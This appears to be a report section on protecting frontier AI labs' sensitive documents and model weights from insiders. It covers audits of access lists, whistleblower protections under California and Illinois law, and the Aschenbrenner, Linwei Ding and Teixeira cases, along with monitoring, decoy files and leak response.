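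An audit proves less the more the auditor relies on the lab's word. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors take most of what the lab tells them at face value. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves over several months, which can expose gaps between written policy and what staff do, but they could still miss a long-running effort to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more.

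An audit can also check only what the lab has promised. Stelling and colleagues found many published commitments too vague to verify, and they gave seven of the 12 companies no marks for involving internal auditors. If a framework says only that the lab "limits access appropriately", an Illinois auditor will have little to test the lab's practices against.

### Checking who can open the weight-storage design

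Suppose a lab's framework makes a more precise promise, that only people on HERON's authorisation list can open the weight-storage design. The list has 40 names. Okafor, an auditor, has to confirm the promise, and the lab doesn't want her to read the design. She can do most of the work without reading it:

1. **Identify the file.** On the lab's screen, Okafor sees the title page and headings, so she knows that the lab isn't testing a decoy. The lab calculates the file's hash, and she checks before each later test that the hash hasn't changed.
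2. **Compare the lists.** While she watches, an administrator asks the document system for every account that can open the file, including those with access through groups. The result shows staff numbers instead of names. It has 43 entries. Two of the extra accounts belong to programs, and the third belongs to an engineer who left the storage team in August.
3. **Sample the log.** Readers opened the file 6,000 times in the past year. The full log would show when each of them works, so Okafor picks 300 openings at random and sees only those. She checks that each reader was on the list that day.
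4. **Test refusals.** She chooses ten employees who aren't on the list. Each tries to open the file through its direct link, the search page and the AI assistant. Then a listed reader opens the same link with the screen turned away from her. Otherwise the ten refusals might mean only that the link was broken.
5. **Check that the log noticed.** The log should now show 30 new refusals and one new opening. If some are missing, the sample she took earlier is worth much less.

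The promise failed at step 2. The lab can remove the engineer's access, and either remove the two programs' access too or add them to the list with a named person responsible for each. Okafor then repeats the query. She should still report the original result, because the lab wasn't keeping its promise when she arrived.

The sample can't show that nobody unauthorised opened the file. If 60 of the 6,000 openings, or 1 per cent, were by people not on the list, a random sample of 300 would miss all 60 about 5 per cent of the time. If only one opening was unauthorised, the sample would probably miss it. Okafor can do better by having a program compare all 6,000 entries with the list and show her only the mismatches, but she then has to check that the program works.

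Someone hiding an intrusion might also have deleted entries from the document system's log. Okafor can therefore draw her sample from the key service's records of the keys it released, and look for the matching entries in that log. To escape this check, an intruder would have had to alter both sets of records in the same way.

None of these tests would find a screenshot in a chat channel. The lab can search its chats and tickets for distinctive phrases from the design while Okafor watches, and show her the number of matches. She can report that on 14 October the document system admitted only listed accounts and refused ten unlisted employees on every route she tried, but she still shouldn't write that only listed people can reach the information.

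### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Visiting auditors see a lab only when it is expecting them. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

Little is publicly known about which documents these evaluators may read. An evaluator who can talk to researchers and test models might still have no access to penetration-test reports or authorisation lists. Without them, the evaluator could say very little about whether the weights are safe.

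An evaluator who stays for months could run Okafor's refusal test without warning and check whether the engineer's access stayed off after she left. But a permanent evaluator also keeps access to sensitive documents, and may come to think of the lab's staff as colleagues. The lab can limit his access to one compartment at a time, with an end date, and his own employer could replace him every year so that he doesn't become too close to the staff. If a compartment's owner refuses him a document, he needs someone above the owner to appeal to, such as a board committee, and the right to publish the fact that the lab refused.

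### Staff who raise concerns

Employees may notice problems that no auditor thought to ask about, but most have signed agreements not to discuss their work. In California, a frontier developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers. This applies to a compartment's own confidentiality agreement, since it is a contract.

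The protection has conditions. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of the law on frontier AI, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident involving a model. The employee may report it to:

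- the state's attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- someone with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.

Illinois has nearly the same rule and adds its emergency management agency to the list. Neither state includes journalists or outside researchers.

The whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a security engineer, but an electrician who finds the door of the weight store wedged open would probably have to rely on general state whistleblower laws. Employees in New York also have to rely on those laws, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

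Large developers in Illinois must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. California's SB 53 contains the same duty, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois requirement as an advance on it. California's law gives employees stronger protection in court. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. The Illinois act has no such rule and doesn't create a right to sue, although an employee may have a claim under the state's older whistleblower law.

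US federal law also gives people immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity extends beyond covered employees and includes contractors.

SB 53 and SB 315 protect the disclosure of information, but they don't specify whether an employee may copy a whole Highly restricted file as proof. An employee can reduce the danger to everyone by describing the problem and giving the file's title and version, so that the attorney general can request the file from the lab. Labs should include this advice in the notice of rights that both states require them to give covered employees, because a frightened employee may otherwise email the file to himself.

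Narrow compartments make it harder for any one person to have reasonable cause to believe that there is a serious problem. Suppose a HERON reader knows that the lab has postponed encrypting one backup until December, and a guard knows that the lock on hall 3 keeps failing. The backup is in hall 3. Each knows about only one minor fault, so neither has enough information to suspect that a thief could walk out with usable weights.

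A lab can appoint someone outside both teams to receive concerns from every compartment. This person needs the right to ask any owner a question, such as "What is in hall 3 that depends on the lock?", and to get an answer within a day or two. They don't need access to the documents.

Small compartments also weaken whistleblowers' anonymity. If 15 people can read the key-recovery procedure, an anonymous report that quotes it must have come from one of them or from someone they told. If the access log shows that only two people opened the procedure that week, the author is easy to guess. The person who receives reports should remove such details before passing them on, and nobody named in a report should be able to search the logs for its author.

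### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, in April 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He and the company agree that he had criticised its security, but they disagree about whether it dismissed him for that.

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo that called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its secrets. He said he shared the memo with board members after a serious security incident, and OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI later dismissed him, he said, it told him the memo was a major reason.

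The leak that OpenAI cited involved a different document. By his account, it was a set of ideas about the safety and security preparations that advanced AI would need, and he had sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first and that colleagues often shared documents this way. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, a planning date he considered already public.

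OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". It disputed his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the security incident and informed its board before he joined.

Neither the memo nor the document Aschenbrenner shared is public, so outsiders can't judge whether the document contained secrets or what part the memo played. Aschenbrenner called the sharing normal practice, while OpenAI called it a leak. A classification label and a written rule on outside sharing would have settled some of that argument by showing whether he was allowed to share the document.

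The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 took effect after this case, and they would have treated the two documents differently. Board members arguably have authority over an employee, so the memo to them might have been protected if Aschenbrenner counted as a covered employee and the danger he described was great enough. SB 53 doesn't protect sending a document to outside researchers, regardless of its contents.

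When an employee who has recently criticised a lab's security is accused of leaking, someone who wasn't a subject of the criticism should decide the case. That person should record which passage was confidential, which rule made it confidential, and how the lab has treated other employees who shared similar material.

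## Detecting misuse, reviewing access and responding to leaks

In the example of Okafor's audit, an engineer who had left the storage team in August could still open the weight-storage design. He had done nothing wrong, and nobody had decided that he should keep his access. Leftover permissions like his add up to permission drift, the growing gap between who has access and who still needs it.

When a reorganisation moves people to new teams, their new managers ask for the access they need but rarely mention access they no longer need. When a project ends and its owner moves on, the compartment can stay open with nobody in charge. An on-call engineer may get emergency access for four hours, have it extended until Monday, and still have it months later.

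Suppose 40 people need access to a compartment and ten of them change jobs each year. If the owner adds ten replacements a year and removes nobody, the list has 70 names after three years, and 30 of those people no longer need access. Setting an end date for each person's access prevents most of this, unless a busy owner renews every name at once.

### Reviewing who still needs access

A lab can review access on the same schedule as classification labels, every three months for Highly restricted documents and every year for Restricted ones. It should also review a compartment as soon as a project ends or a team is reorganised. A review has six steps:

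1. An administrator lists every person and program that can open the documents, including through groups.
2. The owner compares this list with the authorisation list and the staff directory, and removes anyone who has left or whom nobody approved.
3. The administrator adds the date on which each remaining person last opened a document.
4. The owner writes down a current task for each person who should stay, and removes the rest.
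5. A tester who isn't on the list tries to open the documents by every route, including the AI assistant.
6. Someone outside the owner's team picks ten of the people who stayed and asks them what they use the documents for.

An owner who sees 120 names with "keep" already ticked will probably approve all 120, so the form should start with every box empty. If the owner doesn't respond within ten working days, the lab should suspend access for everyone except on-call staff. A reader suspended by mistake loses about an hour.

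### Four measures of drift

Four measures show whether the access scheme is still working. The table applies them to a cluster network diagram with 120 authorised readers, 18 of whom opened it in the last 90 days. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Formula | Result for the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readers who use the document | Readers who opened it in the last 90 days ÷ authorised readers | 18 ÷ 120 = 15% |
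| Median age of exceptions | Middle value of (today − date granted) for all open exceptions | Ages of 3, 12, 40, 95 and 400 days give 40 days |
| Hours from departure to revocation | Time when the last route closed − time when the person left | Four leavers took 1, 2, 5 and 90 hours, a median of 3.5 |
| Share of test requests correctly refused | Test requests refused ÷ test requests that the system should refuse | 57 ÷ 60 = 95% |

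Some of the other 102 readers may still need access, so the 15 per cent figure alone doesn't justify removing them all. Suppose 27 of them are on call and would need the diagram in an outage, and the other 75 can't name a task that requires it. Removing those 75 leaves 45 readers. If each reader has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the diagram in a year, the annual risk of a leak falls from about 11 to 4 per cent.

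The lab should report the longest delay and the oldest exception alongside each median, because medians can hide the worst cases. Half the leavers lost access within 3.5 hours, but one kept it for nearly four days, and one exception has been open for more than a year.

All three failed refusals need to be fixed, whatever the percentage. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a fault that the tests missed.

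If staff learn that unused access lapses, some may open the diagram every few weeks just to keep their access. The owner should therefore ask even regular readers what task they need it for.

### The theft that Google missed

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented case of an insider taking an AI developer's documents. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. During that time, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

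The files described how Google builds supercomputers for AI. They covered the design of its own chips, the machines that hold them, the software that makes thousands of chips work together and a custom network card. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

According to The Wire China's account of the trial, Google's monitoring software missed Ding's uploads because it recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, and because his way of copying removed details it used to recognise sensitive documents.

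Google noticed some later uploads in December 2023, while Ding was in China. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator then closed the case, by which time Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of December, 19 months after they began. It searched Ding's activity history after an outsider reported that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. The evidence was already in Google's logs, so searching his history on 8 December might have exposed the theft three weeks sooner.

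The badge records contained another warning sign. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at his office on three days in December when Ding was in China. Prosecutors described a Google alert for mismatches between where a person's badge is scanned and where they log in, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag this one. A lab can test such an alert by having someone scan a travelling employee's badge, with that employee's agreement, and checking whether security staff notice.

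Prosecutors said Google restricted the documents to employees whose jobs related to the subject. But Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents and that some had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). These were the defence's claims rather than court findings, and the jury convicted Ding. Giving fewer employees access might not have stopped him, because his job gave him a reason to read many of the documents.

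In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge acquitted him of espionage because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The convictions for stealing trade secrets stood.

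On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone else.

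### When someone leaves

Ding told his manager on 26 December that he was resigning, with 5 January as his last day. Two days later he tried to open many internal documents, and the system blocked access to some of them. Google suspended his network access that night because of the outside tip, not his resignation.

Google revoked the employee's access a week before his last day but about two days after he resigned, and he used that time to look for more documents. A lab should therefore record, for everyone who leaves, when it revoked access relative to both the resignation and the last day.

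The Wire China reports that on the morning after his suspension, Ding entered the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of exported files from his work laptop. Google locked the laptop about an hour after he arrived. When a lab suspends someone, a single command should disable their accounts, end their active sessions, lock their devices, deactivate their badges and notify reception not to issue them a guest badge.

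When an employee resigns, the manager should tell the security team within the hour and list the documents needed for the handover. Access to everything else ends that day. Someone then checks which documents the employee opened, printed or uploaded over the past year, which may reveal a theft too gradual to notice in a single day's activity. On the last day, the lab ends the remaining access, collects equipment and changes any shared codes the person knew. It should also ask vendors to close the employee's logins to their systems.

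Most people who resign are honest, so the lab should apply the same procedure to everyone and tell staff about it in advance. An internal transfer needs a shorter procedure. The employee keeps the laptop and badge but loses access to the old team's compartments on the day of the move, unless the owner approves a short handover. For a dismissal, the lab should cut access just before the meeting, because an angry employee could copy many documents in an afternoon.

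### Jack Teixeira's clearance

The US military has formal clearances, marked documents and guarded rooms, but it still failed to enforce need-to-know in the case of Jack Teixeira. Teixeira, a junior airman, maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He held a top-secret clearance because those computers carried secret material, but his job didn't require him to read it. In 2022 and 2023 he shared hundreds of pages of this material on the chat service Discord. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

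The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that people in Teixeira's unit had seen warning signs. Colleagues saw him taking notes from intelligence reports and asking questions that his job didn't require. Supervisors told him to stop but left his access in place, and they later learned that he was still reading intelligence unrelated to his work.

The inspector general found that some members of the unit knew much of this and deliberately didn't report all of it, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. If any of them had reported it, officials would probably have restricted his access and shortened the leak by several months.

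The unit had also given intelligence briefings to its technical support staff so they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general concluded that the briefings revealed more than those staff needed and made colleagues less sure when to question someone's need to know.

Teixeira's clearance meant that officials considered him trustworthy, but it didn't establish that he needed to read any particular report. An AI lab could also mistake a background check for permission to browse. This is most likely with administrators, who can often reach every compartment.

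### Behaviour monitoring

Monitoring can find some misuse by people on the authorisation list. Software builds a profile of each person's usual activity, such as which compartments they use, how many documents they open and at what hours, and flags departures from it. If Ruiz normally opens five HERON documents a week and one night opens 200, the software alerts an analyst.

A patient thief can stay below that threshold. If Ruiz copied four extra pages a week, he would have 208 after a year, and no single week would look unusual. The software should add up each person's activity over months and compare it with that of colleagues in the same job. It can also check whether the documents people open relate to their current tasks, so that an analyst sees that Ruiz kept reading about hall 3 after his work there ended.

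Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce insider-threat programmes at ISL3. Their specialists rated attacks that exploit people and weak procedures as highly feasible for attackers of every capacity, including OC1. Many leaks are accidental, as when an engineer reveals too much at a conference, and document monitoring will not detect these.

### Why most alarms are false

Thieves are so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest people. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, two of whom are thieves, and its detector catches 80 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest employees. On average, it would flag 1.6 thieves (0.8 × 2) and about 50 honest people (0.01 × 4,998), so only about one in 32 of the people flagged would be a thief.

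The table shows how changes to the detector would affect this result.

| Detector | Thieves flagged, on average | Honest staff flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1.6 | 5 | 24% |
| Two detectors like the first, which must agree | 1.3 | 0.5 | 72% |

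Catching every thief barely raises the share of alarms that are real, while cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it a lot. Using two detectors raises it further, but the last row assumes that their mistakes are independent. Two programs that both flag late-night work will flag the same innocent employees. A program that monitors document openings and one that compares badge records with login locations are less likely to make the same mistakes.

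If the lab runs its detector every month and flags a new 1 per cent each time, it will get about 600 false alarms a year, with still only two thieves to find. At Google's volume of six million transfers a day, a rule that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would produce 60 false alarms daily.

An alarm should start a short check. An analyst looks for a work reason for the activity, such as an outage or an audit, and closes most cases in a few minutes without contacting the employee. A case that stays unexplained justifies a full search of the employee's history.

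### Decoy documents

A decoy is a false document that nobody needs for their work, placed where a thief would look. For example, a folder of storage procedures might contain a file called "Backup key recovery (old)" that describes a plausible but useless procedure and names an account that exists only to raise an alarm. The lab gets one alert if somebody opens the file and a more serious one if somebody tries to use the account.

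Decoys produce few false alarms because honest staff have little reason to open them. Suppose that in a year, one of the two thieves opens the decoy, and so do five honest employees who are curious or lost. One alarm in six is then real, compared with one in 32 for the behaviour detector. Search indexes, backup programs and AI assistants open files automatically, so the lab has to recognise their accounts but still raise an alarm when a person opens the decoy through an assistant.

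Researchers at Columbia University proposed in 2009 that a good decoy document should be believable and attractive to a thief, but one that legitimate users can easily tell apart from real files. The last condition matters in an outage, when a tired engineer might follow a false procedure. The on-call team's list of procedures should never include decoys.

Decoys can also miss a thief who copies only documents from his own job, because he may never come across one. That could have been true of Ding. A lab shouldn't plant false evidence of a safety failure, because employees planning to report a real one would be among the people most likely to open it.

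### Privacy and trust

Fifty false alarms mean an analyst examines the activity of fifty colleagues who have done nothing wrong. A lab can defend this if it monitors work systems and sensitive documents, but it has a much weaker case for reading private messages or tracking people outside work. Staff should know what the lab records, who can see it and when the lab deletes it.

Advance notice of monitoring can also matter legally. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Romanian employee whose employer had monitored his private messages, partly because the national courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him beforehand.

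Labs shouldn't treat nationality as a sign of guilt when they monitor staff. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, two of whom are thieves, and 500 come from one country. Even if both thieves are among those 500, the other 498 are honest. The Wire China notes that rights groups criticised an earlier US campaign against Chinese espionage, in which most prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin failed. A rule about undisclosed outside jobs would have covered Ding, and it can apply to all staff regardless of nationality.

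Teixeira's colleagues held back what they knew partly because they expected an overreaction, so a harsh programme can also weaken detection. Staff are more likely to mention a worrying habit if the usual result is a quiet question and a small change in access. The lab can withhold names from investigators until an analyst has found no innocent explanation, and let employees see and correct the record once a case is closed.

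### The first hours after a leak

Suppose a security engineer finds four pages of HERON's weight-storage design on a public file-sharing site, and a hidden fingerprint points to Ruiz's copy. Whether he leaked it or somebody stole his login, the lab suspends his account, sessions and devices within minutes. It saves the logs before anyone wipes a laptop, because wiping it could destroy evidence of who was responsible. If an intruder may still be inside the network, the security team should look for the intruder's other accounts before suspending Ruiz's, where it can do so safely, because cutting off one account would warn the intruder to use the rest.

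Next, staff look for copies by searching chats, tickets, email and the AI assistant's index for distinctive phrases. They also ask the file-sharing site to remove the pages and preserve its download records. Removal limits new readers, but anyone who has already saved the file still has it.

A lab can't search an employee's personal account. In Ding's case, Google had a signed promise of deletion, while the FBI needed a warrant to see what was in his accounts. Prosecutors' count of the files also grew, from more than 500 in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) to more than 1,000 a year later. A lab should assume that its first count is too low, and that anyone who is known to have taken four pages has the whole design.

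### Changing what the document describes

The owner lists each fact in the leaked design and asks how quickly the lab can change it. The times below are rough guesses.

| Fact in the leaked design | What the lab changes | Time needed | Protection until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-recovery codes | Codes and encryption keys | Hours to days | Block all exports of weights |
| Guard schedule for hall 3 | Shift pattern | One day | Extra guards |
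| Location of the backup rack | Moves the drives to another hall | One week | A guard at the rack |
| Network route to the weight store | Addresses and checkpoints | Several weeks | An alarm on the old route |
| Walls and power feeds | Nothing, in practice | Years | New sensors, locks and patrols |

After a leak, the quickest changes aren't always the most urgent. Replacing encryption keys takes only hours, but a thief who has the old key can still read any backup he has already copied. If the location of the backup rack is the most useful fact to a thief, the lab should post a guard there before it starts changing the network.

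After a leaked design exposes a network route, the lab can move the route and leave the old addresses connected to an empty machine that raises an alarm when anyone tries to connect. Staff will have switched to the new route, so an attempt on the old one may come from somebody using the leaked design.

### Whom to tell

The lab should tell any vendor named in the leaked document within a day, the same deadline it sets for vendors. For example, it might tell a cooling contractor that an outsider has its engineers' names and the dates of their visits, and ask the contractor to confirm any unusual request by phone. The vendor doesn't need a copy of the leaked pages. The lab should give the same warning to employees named in them, because they are now easier to bribe or impersonate.

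Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intrusion became public more than a year later, in July 2024, when *The New York Times* revealed it, citing two people familiar with it. According to the newspaper, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

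OpenAI executives told employees about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They didn't announce it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. This was apparently the incident that OpenAI said it had dealt with before Leopold Aschenbrenner joined.

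OpenAI's reasons for avoiding publicity have some merit, since an announcement could have attracted buyers for the stolen details. They are weaker reasons for not telling the FBI, because a private hacker can sell what he steals to a state, and investigators may know things about him that the company doesn't.

Because the state laws on frontier AI don't list stolen documents as an incident, a lab has to decide in advance whom it will tell. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports as the second most important priority in AI security, and incident response playbooks as the third most cost-effective. A playbook for leaked documents could fit on two pages, with phone numbers for the compartment owners, vendors, lawyers and police. The lab should keep a printed copy, because an intruder may be reading its internal chat.

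### Living with what can't change

If a leaked plan shows that hall 3 shares a wall with the loading bay, the lab can fit vibration sensors, move the most valuable racks away from the wall and add the bay to the guards' route. It should then hire testers to try to break in using the leaked plan. If they succeed, and stronger defences would cost too much, the lab may have to move the weights to another hall.

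The lab also needs to check other sites built to the same design. If a hall is still under construction, moving a wall or power feed may cost far less than guarding the old layout for 20 years.
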